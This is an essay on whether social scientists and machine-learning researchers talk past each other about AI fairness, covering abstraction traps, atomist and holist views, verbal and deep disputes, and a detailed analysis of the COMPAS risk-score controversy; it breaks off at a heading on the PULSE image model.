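# Do social scientists and machine-learning researchers talk past each other about AI ethics?

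## What the two groups count as evidence, harm and a fix

AI ethics is the study of what artificial intelligence does to people and what its makers and users owe them. Many of its disputes are about fairness, and in particular about research on whether models that learn from data treat some groups worse than others. These models find patterns in past records, such as loans repaid, court dates missed and applicants hired, and use the patterns to score new cases. Banks, courts and employers then act on the scores.

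Machine-learning researchers design, train or evaluate AI models in universities and companies. Social scientists are trained to study society; some do fieldwork in courts and welfare offices, while others run experiments or analyse statistics. The two groups have often disagreed, and one common explanation is that they have different epistemological frameworks, meaning working assumptions about what anyone can know, by what methods, and what evidence settles a question. On this account, they use the same words ("bias", "harm", "fair") for different things, and much of the disagreement would go away if they noticed. This explanation is attractive because it blames nobody, but that is also a reason to be careful with it, since people who would prefer a misunderstanding can mistake a dispute over money or justice for one.

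### Five errors of abstraction

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) gave one of the fullest statements of the diagnosis in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They begin with the first day of an introductory computer science course, when students learn abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Computer science could not do without abstraction, but they argue that fairness belongs to whole institutions such as employment and criminal justice, and that looking for it in a tool alone is a category error. In their view, the whole sociotechnical system has to be fair, including the model and the people, rules and institutions through which it has effects. They name five "traps" and use as their running example the pretrial risk score, which estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date and goes to a judge who decides on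 release.

- The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system that has to be fair. A developer may guarantee that a score keeps racial disparity low at certain thresholds, but the guarantee lapses if the judge follows the score in some cases and overrides it in others.
- The portability trap is the failure to see that a tool designed for one setting may mislead or do harm in another. A method that suits hiring may not suit a bail hearing, and even two courts may have different fairness problems.
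- The formalism trap is the failure to see that a formula cannot hold the full meaning of fairness. American employment law treats a large gap in selection rates as an opening step, and then asks whether the employer's test was job-related and whether a less discriminatory one would have served, so a formula that checks only the gap leaves out most of the law.
- The ripple effect trap is the failure to see how a tool changes the people and institutions around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, and a score for dangerousness may push other aims of punishment, such as rehabilitation, into the background.
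- The solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. Someone who starts from the model and works outwards can improve it for years without asking whether the court should simply release most people charged with non-violent crimes.

Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers consider the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build a system. They also grant that many fairness researchers already know their formulas leave things out, which rules out a charge of plain ignorance. Their remaining criticism is that researchers treat procedure, context and political argument as details a formula may drop, when these are part of what fairness is.

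### Atomists and holists

Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022) divide researchers differently in *Atomist or Holist?*. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced an ethics review and began asking authors for a section on the broader impact of their work. The debate over such requirements sometimes turned into name-calling. Greene and colleagues trace the debate to two ideologies. Atomists believe that facts and values are and should stay separate. In their view, scientists find the facts, policy-makers decide what to do about them, and scientists are not responsible for the decision. Atomists see themselves as puzzle solvers, and they worry about reviewers who reject a method for explaining a language model because the model is unfair, even though the method exposed the unfairness. Holists believe that facts and values can't be separated, because values already shape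 which problems researchers choose and how they work. They see themselves as stewards who owe the public a warning because they understand the technology better.

The two accounts sound alike but predict different effects of learning more. Selbst and colleagues think the machine-learning researcher is making a mistake, and one would expect a researcher who learned how courts work to correct it. Greene and colleagues' account doesn't require anyone to be mistaken, so an atomist could spend a year reading sociology, repeat every holist argument accurately, and still be an atomist.

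*Atomist or Holist?* is a work of philosophy and intellectual history that uses no surveys or interviews. It also associates atomists with individualism, markets and a tragic sense of human limits, and holists with feminism, communitarianism and utopian hopes. It is far from obvious that actual people hold these beliefs together. A statistician can think that statisticians should stay out of bail policy and still vote for socialists. Greene and colleagues concede that the scheme hides variety, and describe themselves as one mostly atomist, one mostly holist and one moderate.

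### Evidence, harm and fixes

Machine-learning researchers typically gather evidence by testing a model on held-out data (records the model did not see in training) or on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases that anyone can use to score any model. Such a test takes little effort, can be repeated, and produces a number that other researchers can check. That number measures how well the model does on cases like those in the test, but not what a judge will do with the model's score.

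Social scientists study how people use a technology in practice. Selbst and colleagues cite the sociologist Steve Barley, who studied the arrival of CT scanners in two otherwise identical hospitals and found that the machines became a resource in an existing power struggle between radiologists and technicians. A test of image quality would not have shown this. Historians trace how the categories in a dataset came about. Economists and psychologists run experiments, such as giving a score to only some caseworkers and comparing their decisions with those of the others.

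Domínguez Hernández and Galanos (2023), in *A toolkit of dilemmas*, describe drawbacks to both approaches. They write that measurement is precise, but people may accept a result because a computer produced it. Critique catches harmful generalisations but tends to end in recommendations too vague for system builders to apply. Machine-learning researchers often acknowledge the limits of measurement. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on testing language models, concedes that a benchmark of unequal performance does not measure real outcomes directly, but defends it as easier to create and a likely sign of later harm. The defence is reasonable, but finding out whether differences in score lead to harm requires evidence that the benchmark cannot provide.

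People also disagree about what counts as harm. In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach introduced a distinction that both sides now use. A harm of allocation occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan, from members of some group. A harm of representation occurs when a system portrays a group in a way that demeans it or lowers its standing. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of a search engine that returned pornographic websites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) explains that a stereotype causes allocative harm if it leads a lender to discriminate, and is still a representational harm if it changes no lending decision.

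Fairness metrics, the formulas that compare a model's outputs or errors across groups, mostly concern allocation, because researchers wrote them for problems of classification and decision. Ease of measurement also plays a part. The documentation of Fairlearn, a software package for assessing fairness, says the package is best suited to harms of allocation and of service quality because these are the easiest to measure. Some machine-learning researchers also address how groups are portrayed. In *Fairness in representation*, Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019) defined stereotyping mathematically, on the principle that one must quantify a representational harm to minimise it.

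Many social scientists would dispute that principle, and the difficulty is real. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) separate what a language system does from its effect on the world, and locate the harm in the effect. A benchmark can score only the system's behaviour. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports interviews with 12 practitioners who evaluated language systems for such harms. They wanted to use the public measuring tools but often could not.

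Social scientists also count being subjected to the system at all as a kind of harm, one that falls under neither heading. A defendant who has to report on a questionnaire how many of her friends have been arrested may object to the question, no matter how accurate her score is. A fairness metric doesn't measure this harm, because it compares people whom the system has already scored.

Views about fixes follow from views about harm. A technical fix changes the data, the model or the threshold, but not the institution. It might, for instance, add a constraint that makes errors more equal across groups. Crawford, a prominent critic, said on a Microsoft Research podcast (2018) that "there is no quick technical fix to bias". Critics like her would rather change the institution or build nothing. Greene and colleagues mention a team, with Chelsea Barabas as first author, that refused to build an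 algorithm because it might reinforce injustice in the prison system.

Some of this is division of labour rather than disagreement. A doctoral student in computer science can change a loss function, the quantity that a model minimises in training, but cannot change the bail laws. Selbst and colleagues accept that a designer may have to build a risk score where the law requires one, as it does for sentencing in Pennsylvania. The two groups' actual disagreement is about what a researcher may take as given, and whether improving a tool helps a bad institution survive.

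### Why "two groups" is too simple

The contrast drawn so far between machine-learning researchers and social scientists is a crude description of the people involved. Economists, criminologists and many psychologists are social scientists, and they are used to working with held-out data and error rates. Greene and colleagues group economics and quantitative social science with physics and computer science, among the atomists, and put qualitative social science with law and the humanities, among the holists. If they are right, the divide falls within social science, between its quantitative and qualitative branches.

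The difference also appears within individual careers. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, two of the five people who described the traps, are computer scientists. In 2015 they helped develop a method for modifying training data so that any classifier trained on it would be fair, and the 2019 paper cites that method as an example of the portable design it warns against. The same paper singles out a "fair wrapper", which fits around any classifier, as a case of abstraction. Hanna Wallach, who co-wrote the wrapper paper, had helped to draw the distinction between allocation and representation a year earlier. These researchers move between two ways of working and can say what each leaves out, so they do not seem trapped in a framework. How common they are is a question for studies of the researchers themselves.

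### Banning the contested word

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a test for whether two people are talking past each other. He calls a dispute verbal when it exists only because the parties disagree about what a word means. In the test, the parties stop using that word and look for a sentence they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute had some substance, and if they don't, it was very probably verbal. Many disputes are partly verbal and partly substantive.

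A distorted dispute is a wider category, in which the parties would disagree less, or about something else, if each understood what the other was claiming. One can detect it by comparing whatever disagreement survives the ban with what the parties thought they were arguing about. It helps if each party restates the other's claim until the other is satisfied, an exercise that Greene and colleagues borrow from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers.

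In a December 2017 keynote reported by Gizmodo, Crawford pointed out that "bias" has a specific mathematical meaning in machine learning, usually an error in estimation or a sample that over- or under-represents part of the population. Outside the field, it more often means an unjust difference in how groups are treated.

Suppose a housing company uses a model to predict which applicants will fall behind on rent, and turns away those whose predicted risk is too high. Mira, who builds models, says the model is not biased. Tom, a sociologist, says it is. If they have to explain why without using the word "biased", each accepts the other's explanation. Mira says the predictions fit the company's records equally well on the east and west sides of town. Among last year's tenants with a predicted risk of one in ten, about one in ten fell behind on each side. Tom says the company turns away 30 of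 every 100 applicants from the east side and 15 of every 100 from the west because east-side wages are lower, and that those wages are lower because employers refused for decades to hire the people who live there.

If Mira and Tom both think the gap is unjust and want the company to change its rule, their dispute was only verbal. But if Mira thinks a landlord may turn away anyone who is unlikely to pay, while Tom thinks nobody should lose a home because of an injustice done to them, they disagree about values, and further audits of the model won't resolve that. Or Tom may suspect that east-side managers record a payment as late after three days and west-side managers after ten. In that case the disagreement is factual, and they can settle it by checking the ledgers. In the last two cases the original dispute was distorted, because Mira and Tom argued about a property of the model when they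 disagreed about landlords' duties or about bookkeeping.

The test has two limits. First, Chalmers observes that some words matter in themselves. Whether an act counts as "torture" affects what people think of it, even if a philosopher carefully separates the word's senses. Mira and Tom could likewise agree on every fact and value and still fight over the word "biased", because a newspaper or a court will act on it. Second, the test can be used to check claims but not motives. If Mira's employer sells the model, she has a reason to prefer one meaning, and finding that out takes a different kind of evidence.

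### Where the test gives out

Chalmers himself describes a class of exceptions to the test. Suppose that Mira and Tom go on to disagree about what landlords ought to do, and someone bans "ought", then "right", then "unjust". They would soon have no words left in which to disagree, but that wouldn't mean they agreed. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute, which is one that involves a concept so basic that nobody can restate the issue in simpler terms. The test can bring people to a moral disagreement but can't take them any further.

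People may also share too little to agree on what would settle a question. Robert Fogelin, in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), says that argument depends on shared procedures for settling questions. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up, because both trust the record book. In a deep disagreement, the parties' underlying principles clash, so they can be unbiased, consistent and well informed and still have no way to settle it. Fogelin's main example is the dispute over affirmative action quotas. One side assumes that only individuals have moral claims, and the other that groups can have claims against groups, so they could agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree about quotas. Fairness research has the same split, since some of its metrics compare groups and others measure whether similar individuals get similar treatment.

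Fogelin concluded that deep disagreements have no rational resolution. Richard Feldman (2005) replied that they can be resolved rationally. Leah Henderson's *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (2020) distinguishes two readings of Fogelin: either framework principles by their nature end argument, or the parties lack common ground. The second reading is more hopeful for researchers, who can sometimes build common ground by agreeing in advance on what result would change their minds. Suppose a fieldworker reports from forty interviews that judges rely on the score, and a modeller does not count the interviews as evidence. Banning contested words will isolate the claim in dispute but will not give them an agreed way to settle it. They might still agree on a trial whose result both would accept. Fogelin also warned that deep disagreements need not be common, and that a heated dispute may not be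 deep.

The last difficulty concerns the word itself. W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a bowling game with no score, in which the champions are whoever plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and each team's supporters insist that theirs are the true champions. They would agree that one team is better at fast bowling and the other at straight bowling, and still carry on arguing. Gallie thought that "art", "democracy" and "social justice" work this way. Each is a term of praise for something with several parts, which people can rank differently, and each user knows that others use the word differently and intends to defend their own use against theirs.

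Gallie and Chalmers disagree here. Chalmers would split "fair" into fair-one and fair-two, settle what is good about each, and treat the question of which is *really* fairness as mostly pointless. Gallie thought competing over the word could be worthwhile, because each side may do better if it has to win over the other's supporters. But he thought this applied only when, among other conditions, the rival users all look back to a common exemplar whose authority they accept. If they have no such exemplar, the word is just confused and they should split it.

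The competing uses of "fair" plausibly share an exemplar in anti-discrimination law. The 2015 method that Friedler and Venkatasubramanian helped to write based its measure on the 80 per cent rule, which American regulators use to judge gaps in selection rates, and critics of such measures appeal to the rest of the same legal doctrine. "Biased" has no shared exemplar that links a statistician's talk of a biased estimate to a campaigner's talk of a biased court. The ban should therefore work well in disputes over "biased" but leave much of the disagreement over "fair" unresolved.

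## The COMPAS risk score: two meanings of a fair prediction

In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published an article about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a set of scores that a company then called Northpointe sold to criminal justice agencies. A defendant answers a questionnaire at the jail, and the software produces scores from 1 to 10, one of which estimates the risk of a new offence. ProPublica reported that scores like these inform decisions at every stage of the criminal justice system, from setting bond onward. In its headline, ProPublica called the software biased against black people, and Northpointe denied this. The dispute is a good test of the claim that people talk past each other about AI ethics, because both sides used the same records and disagreed about very few of the numbers.

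### ProPublica's count

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county mainly used the score to decide whom to release. They then matched these people to court records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, just under 4 per cent of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted people as recidivists if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

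COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe wrote in its user guide that both draw more interest from supervising agencies than low scores. The comparison covered 7,214 people with two years of records, of whom 6,150 were black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
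| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Had a higher-risk score | 59% | 35% |
| Higher-risk score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation mainly on two kinds of error. A false positive is a defendant who got a higher-risk score but was not arrested again, and the false positive rate is the share of such people among all defendants who were not arrested again. This rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants (805 out of 1,795) as for white defendants (349 out of 1,488). False negatives, defendants who got a low score but were arrested again, were much more common among white defendants. ProPublica also used regression, a statistical method, to compare defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history, and with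 the same record of later arrest. Among these, black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to have a higher-risk score.

### Northpointe and the criminologists reply

Northpointe, since renamed equivant, answered with a 37-page paper. The company's *Response to ProPublica* still attributes the "false conclusion of racial bias" to statistical and technical errors. Northpointe preferred to measure fairness by predictive parity, which requires a higher-risk score to be equally likely to be right in each group. The figures of 63 and 59 per cent come close. On this view, even an unbiased score should produce unequal error rates when groups have different rates of arrest. According to ProPublica, the company also dismissed the errors as having "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". There is a reason for this, callous as it sounds. A judge at a bail hearing has a score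 but doesn't know who will have a new arrest, and so needs to know what the score means.

Three criminologists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They said that they were neither advocating COMPAS nor endorsing risk scores in sentencing. They worried that a bad study would discourage legislators from using a tool that could help to reduce imprisonment, a change they thought would benefit minorities most. They were also plainly annoyed, and suggested that the reporters might have asked "a criminologist".

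Flores and colleagues' main complaint was that a standard for this question already existed. Psychologists and educational researchers have long had to decide whether entrance examinations are biased, and their professional bodies publish *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Under that standard, bias depends on whether a given score predicts the same outcome for members of each group. A difference in average scores does not show bias. Flores and colleagues checked calibration, which holds when people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group. They found that 29 per cent of white and 35 per cent of black defendants with low scores had a new arrest. The figures were 53 and 56 per cent in the medium band, and 73 and 75 per cent in the high band. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of a new arrest by about 1.3 for both groups.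 Once they took the score into account, race added nothing statistically significant.

They also compared how well the score ranked people. If one draws at random a person who had a new arrest and a person who did not, the first has the higher score about 70 per cent of the time among black defendants and 69 per cent among white defendants. (A coin would manage 50.)

Their other criticisms vary in strength. They fairly objected that ProPublica had drawn a conclusion from a result that missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, in a sample of more than 10,000. They also pointed out, correctly, that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. But Broward County was using the scales on defendants awaiting trial, so this criticism applies at least as much to the county as to the reporters who studied that use.

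Flores and colleagues' objection to the false positive figures is weaker. ProPublica had counted both medium and high scores as "high risk", so they repeated the count with only the high scores. The false positive rates fell to 14 per cent for black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. Flores and colleagues presented this as a somewhat different pattern, but the ratio between the groups had grown from about two to almost three. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica made the same point about the company's version of the objection.

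### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' figures are tied together by a simple identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, in this case a new arrest. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates defined above. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people with a higher-risk score who are arrested again. Predictive parity means that PPV is equal across groups.

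The identity follows from counting the same people in two ways. In a group of 1,000 people where p is 0.51, 510 will have a new arrest. If FNR is 0.28, 72 per cent of those 510, or about 367 people, have a higher-risk score. If PPV is 0.63, those 367 are 63 per cent of everyone with a higher-risk score, so about 583 people have one and about 216 of them are false positives. Since 490 people in the group have no new arrest, the false positive rate is 216 out of 490, or 44 per cent.

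If the base rate is 0.39 instead, and PPV and FNR stay the same, 72 per cent of the 390 people with a new arrest have a higher-risk score, or about 281 people. They make up 63 per cent of the roughly 446 people with a higher-risk score, so about 165 are false positives. Since 610 people have no new arrest, the false positive rate is 27 per cent. The two groups' false positive rates are 17 points apart, even though PPV and FNR are the same in both groups.

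The actual gap in Broward was larger, at 21 points, because the white false negative rate was 48 per cent, not 28. The score flagged fewer white defendants, both those who reoffended and those who didn't. So if PPV is equal, the difference in base rates makes some imbalance unavoidable, but it doesn't determine how large the imbalance is or which error rate it affects. Chouldechova considered two alternatives. The first was to keep PPV equal and lower the black false positive rate to the white one, but this would raise the false negative rate for black defendants to about 70 per cent. The second was to give up equal PPV, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group, which she thought might be better in at least some cases.

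She also showed how the imbalance could affect defendants. Suppose a court adds a fixed amount to the sentence of anyone labelled high risk. Among people who would not be arrested again, the groups' average sentences would differ by that amount multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With a 12-month addition and the Broward rates, black defendants who would not be arrested again would serve about two and a half months longer on average than their white counterparts.

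Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result, which doesn't require anyone to choose a cut-off. They stated three conditions on scores that express probabilities:

- Calibration within groups: among people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, three in ten have the outcome.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
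- Balance for the positive class: people who do have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have the same base rate. If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. That average is also the weighted average of x, the average score of people who have the outcome, and y, the average score of people who do not, so p = px + (1−p)y. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If y is above zero, the equation gives p/(1−p) = y/(1−x), which allows only one value of p, so the base rates must be equal. If y is zero, x must be 1, and the score is perfect.

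The exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates, are of little use in court. Nobody can predict arrests perfectly, and when base rates are equal, one way to meet all three conditions is to give everybody the same score, which doesn't help a judge identify who is riskier. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal, so asking for the conditions only approximately doesn't help either. A judge who estimated risks by intuition, without software, would face the same limits.

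Social scientists had met this problem forty years before machine-learning researchers rediscovered it. Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that Hunter and Schmidt wrote in a psychology journal in 1976 that two such definitions of test bias "almost invariably conflict".

### What is left without the word "biased"

Chalmers's test of banning the contested word works well on much of this dispute. Stated without "biased", ProPublica's claim is that among people who had no new arrest, a larger share of black than of white defendants had higher-risk scores. Northpointe's claim is that among people with higher-risk scores, about the same share of each group had a new arrest. Both claims are true, and neither side needed to deny the other's. ProPublica printed the figures behind Northpointe's claim, 63 and 59 per cent, in its own analysis, and Northpointe offered an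 explanation of the error rates, which suggests it accepted that they were real.

The test has to cover more than one word, because "misclassified", "wrongly labelled" and "accurate" are ambiguous in the same way. Each can refer to a share of the people with a given score or to a share of the people with a given outcome. Long observes that the phrase "equal rates of people inaccurately predicted as high risk" describes both measures equally well. ProPublica confused the two measures in its reply to Northpointe, when it wrote that 45 per cent of black "higher risk defendants were misclassified", against 23 per cent of white ones. Those are percentages of the people with no new arrest. Of the people with higher-risk scores, 37 per cent of black and 41 per cent of white defendants had no new arrest, so the rate as ProPublica worded it was higher for white defendants.

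ProPublica also made a more technical mistake with likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher-risk score raises the odds of a new arrest. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants, and ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher-risk score was more likely to be arrested again than a black defendant with one. But the odds after seeing a score also depend on the odds before seeing it, which were higher for black defendants. ProPublica's own table shows that black defendants with a higher-risk score were more likely to be arrested again than white defendants with one. This part of the dispute was confusion, and stating the denominators resolves it.

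The remaining disagreement is over which denominator to use. Andrew Gelman, a professor of statistics and political science whom ProPublica consulted, said that the system might be unbiased from the perspective of the sentencer and biased from that of a defendant. A judge who sees a score wants to know how often people with that score have a new arrest. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble is concerned with how often the system flags people who, like her, would have done so. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem shows that no score can meet both standards when base rates differ, but it doesn't establish which standard a court should choose. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledged this and declined to recommend a way of resolving the conflict.

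Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, used COMPAS as their example of what goes wrong when disciplines use one word for several ideas. They argued that the debate was bitter partly because people were unclear about how they were assessing fairness. They proposed a "fairness analytic", a list of questions for the parties to answer before they argue: what fairness is for, what it should deliver, to whom it is owed, from whose point of view something is fair, and where the system under discussion begins and ends.

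When Mulligan and colleagues put the COMPAS dispute through these questions, they found that everyone could agree on the purpose of fairness, which is to treat people with dignity and respect. The parties disagreed about what fairness should deliver. Courts and Northpointe wanted a procedure that rates the same risk in the same way, ProPublica and civil rights groups looked at the consequences for each group, and individual defendants wanted justice in their own case. The answers also differed on what counts as part of the system. Computer scientists tend to use "algorithm" for the calculation, while many social scientists use it for the whole arrangement of people and machines. Both ProPublica and Northpointe judged the calculation alone, which is an example of what Selbst and colleagues call the framing trap. Mulligan and colleagues cite the sociologist Angèle Christin, who found that judges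 sometimes ignored risk scores and that probation officers adjusted the inputs until a tool gave the score they thought right.

The analytic is useful, but its results do not support the idea that the quarrel was mostly a confusion between disciplines. Mulligan and colleagues themselves conclude that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about what fairness requires, and that each definition serves somebody's interests. Northpointe, for example, had a product to sell. The parties also do not line up by discipline. The company and the criminologists relied on a standard from psychology, a social science. ProPublica's reporters relied on error rates, which Chouldechova links to a definition that the machine-learning researchers Hardt, Price and Srebro had proposed in 2016. If the two groups had argued from their own traditions, their positions would probably have been closer to the reverse.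 The impossibility theorem also came from a mixed group, since Mullainathan is an economist.

### Whether unequal false positive rates are unfair

Several writers think that treating the COMPAS dispute as a conflict between two sound ideas of fairness gives ProPublica's measure too much credit.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, begin with a statistical point they call infra-marginality: a group's error rates depend on how risk is distributed within it, even when every risk is judged correctly. Suppose that everyone's true risk is either 60 per cent or 20 per cent, and that a court knows each person's risk and detains everyone at 60 per cent. In one group of 100 people, 50 are at the higher risk. If everyone were released, 20 of those 50 would stay out of trouble, as would 40 of the other 50. The court therefore detains 20 of the 60 people who would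 stay out of trouble, a false positive rate of 33 per cent. In another group of 100, only 20 people are at the higher risk. Eight of them would stay out of trouble, as would 64 of the other 80, so the false positive rate is 8 out of 72, or 11 per cent. The first group's rate is three times the second's, even though the court has treated people at the same risk in the same way.

To equalise the rates, the court would have to detain some low-risk people in the second group or release some high-risk people in the first. Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather apply one threshold to everybody, using the best available estimates of risk. They allow exceptions where a decision has wider effects, such as when a bank's lending changes how wealth is distributed in the long run.

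They also argue that calibration does not guarantee fairness. A bank that wanted to avoid lending to a minority could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If people in a neighbourhood default at similar rates whatever their race, the scores would be calibrated, and the bank could use them to refuse loans to creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. So even if Northpointe's evidence was correct, it could rule out only one kind of unfair treatment and could not show that COMPAS treated black defendants fairly.

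COMPAS was not calibrated by sex. ProPublica found that 61 per cent of men with high scores were arrested again within two years, compared with 48 per cent of women with high scores, so a high score overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. By the company's own standard, this was a clearer case of bias than any of the figures on race, but it drew much less attention.

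Long, a philosopher, makes the moral case against equal false positive rates. He imagines a teacher grading two sections of a class. In the first, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, the numbers are reversed. In both sections, one in five of the papers she gives a B deserves an A. She gives 10 Bs in the first section, of which 2 are mistakes, and 20 in the second, of which 4 are. So she marks down 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A in the first section, a false positive rate of 10 per cent, and 4 of the 10 in the second, a rate of 40 per cent.

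One of the unlucky four, Filbert, complains that the grading was unfair to his section. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but has no reason to wish he had been in the other section, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. On Long's view, a difference in error rates isn't unfair to a group if it gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group. Long also imagines a city that gives cash to people at high risk of a new arrest. To equalise false positive rates, the city would have to set a higher bar for black recipients, which nobody would call fairer.

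The argument works for Filbert, whose paper would have been the same in either section, but it is less clear that it carries over to Broward. Suppose a black defendant has three earlier arrests for possessing marijuana, and police in a white neighbourhood would have ignored the same conduct. Unlike Filbert, she has a reason to wish she belonged to the other group, since her score would have been lower. Long can answer that the wrong lies in the policing and in the score's inputs, and that the false positive rate is at most a symptom. That seems right, but it partly supports ProPublica, because a symptom is worth reporting. Long himself says that unequal rates are a reason to look harder at a decision process.

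The grading example doesn't address one version of the defendant's complaint, which is that detaining someone who would have done no harm is so bad that a court should tolerate many false negatives to avoid it. People who hold this view should want a higher threshold for everyone. As the criminologists' recount shows, this would lower the false positive rates for both groups without making them equal. Long accepts that different thresholds might be justified if detention does more damage to black defendants and their communities, but the reason would then be the damage, not the unequal rates. Fieldworkers and economists can study how much damage detention does, so the dispute is partly about facts as well as values.

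I think the best reading of the argument is therefore narrow.

Courts have no general duty to equalise false positive rates, but whether COMPAS was fair to black defendants also depends on what the arrest records measure.

### Arrests and crimes

The discussion so far has used a new arrest as the outcome. ProPublica used it because Northpointe had in its own validation study, and the criminologists followed. But a judge who asks about the risk of reoffending wants to know about crimes, and an arrest is only a proxy, a recorded measure that stands in for crime as medical cost can stand in for illness. The impossibility results do not address this problem, because they hold for any outcome, whether or not it is well measured.

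Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, 400 of whom commit an offence. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest 240 of its offenders, but they arrest only 160 in the second. A score that matched the arrest records exactly would rate people in the first neighbourhood as 50% riskier than people in the second, although they offend at the same rate. A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because it would compare the score with the same arrests. The false positive rate would also be distorted, because the 240 offenders whom police missed in the second neighbourhood would count as non-offenders, and a high score for any of them would wrongly count as an error.

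Researchers on every side of the first dispute knew about this problem. Chouldechova wrote that the true outcome of interest is reoffending, "which is not what we observe", and cited FBI figures that put police clearance rates in 2015 at 46 per cent for violent crimes and 19 per cent for property crimes. She warned that tests of fairness may mislead if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the problem label bias. They note that black and white people who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, especially for minor crimes such as drug use, so a model can overstate the risk for minorities. Flores and colleagues listed the reliance on new arrests among their limitations. But elsewhere in the article they took black defendants' higher average scores to reflect "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism", which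 arrest records alone can't establish.

One partial remedy is to predict only arrests for violent offences, which many researchers believe are less open to this distortion. The criminologists' figures show a gap there too: 21 per cent of black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants were arrested for a violent offence within two years. That makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to drug policing. But police clear fewer than half of violent crimes, and there is no record of who committed the rest. The disagreement is therefore about facts that a larger sample of the same arrest records would not settle.

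Long thinks the charge of bias is strongest when it rests on the gap between arrests and crimes. If judges read COMPAS as a measure of reoffending, and police arrest black offenders more readily, then the score is miscalibrated for the judges' purpose. He would correct the miscalibration directly. Equalising false positive rates would push in the same direction in Broward, but for the wrong reason, and in another setting it might push the other way.

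ProPublica's two-year file also contained a data-processing error, which Barenstein (2019) identified in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The reporters correctly left out people without a new arrest whom they could not follow for two full years, but they failed to apply the same cut-off to people with one. The file therefore included too many recidivists. Its overall rate of new arrests was 45.1 per cent, compared with 36.2 per cent after Barenstein's correction.

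The error affects Northpointe's preferred measure more than ProPublica's. False positive rates cover only people with no new arrest, whose records were unaffected, so correcting the error hardly changes them. Predictive values fall because they cover people both with and without a new arrest. With the corrected base rate and ProPublica's overall error rates, the identity gives a positive predictive value of about 52 per cent, compared with the 61 per cent ProPublica reported. This means a higher-risk score in Broward was right only slightly more often than it was wrong. The base rates of 51 and 39 per cent in the worked example come from the same file and are also too high, but the conflict between the measures requires only that the two rates differ.

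By then, machine-learning researchers were also using the Broward records to test methods for making models fairer, because the records were public, small and famous. Michelle Bao, Angela Zhou and colleagues objected to this use in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021). They argued that risk-assessment data contain many measurement errors and biases, and that a method's success on such data supports few conclusions about real courts, where officials have discretion over what happens before and after a score. Researchers who reuse the records because earlier papers did may also adopt those papers' moral assumptions without noticing.

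This complaint resembles the formalism error that Selbst and colleagues described, but it came from inside the field. Venkatasubramanian, who had helped to describe that error, was one of Bao's co-authors. Another was the psychologist Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed 19 risk-assessment tools in 2013. Before the argument began, she had told ProPublica that the data needed to judge the tools' racial bias did "not exist".

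## The PULSE image model: whether biased data explains a biased result

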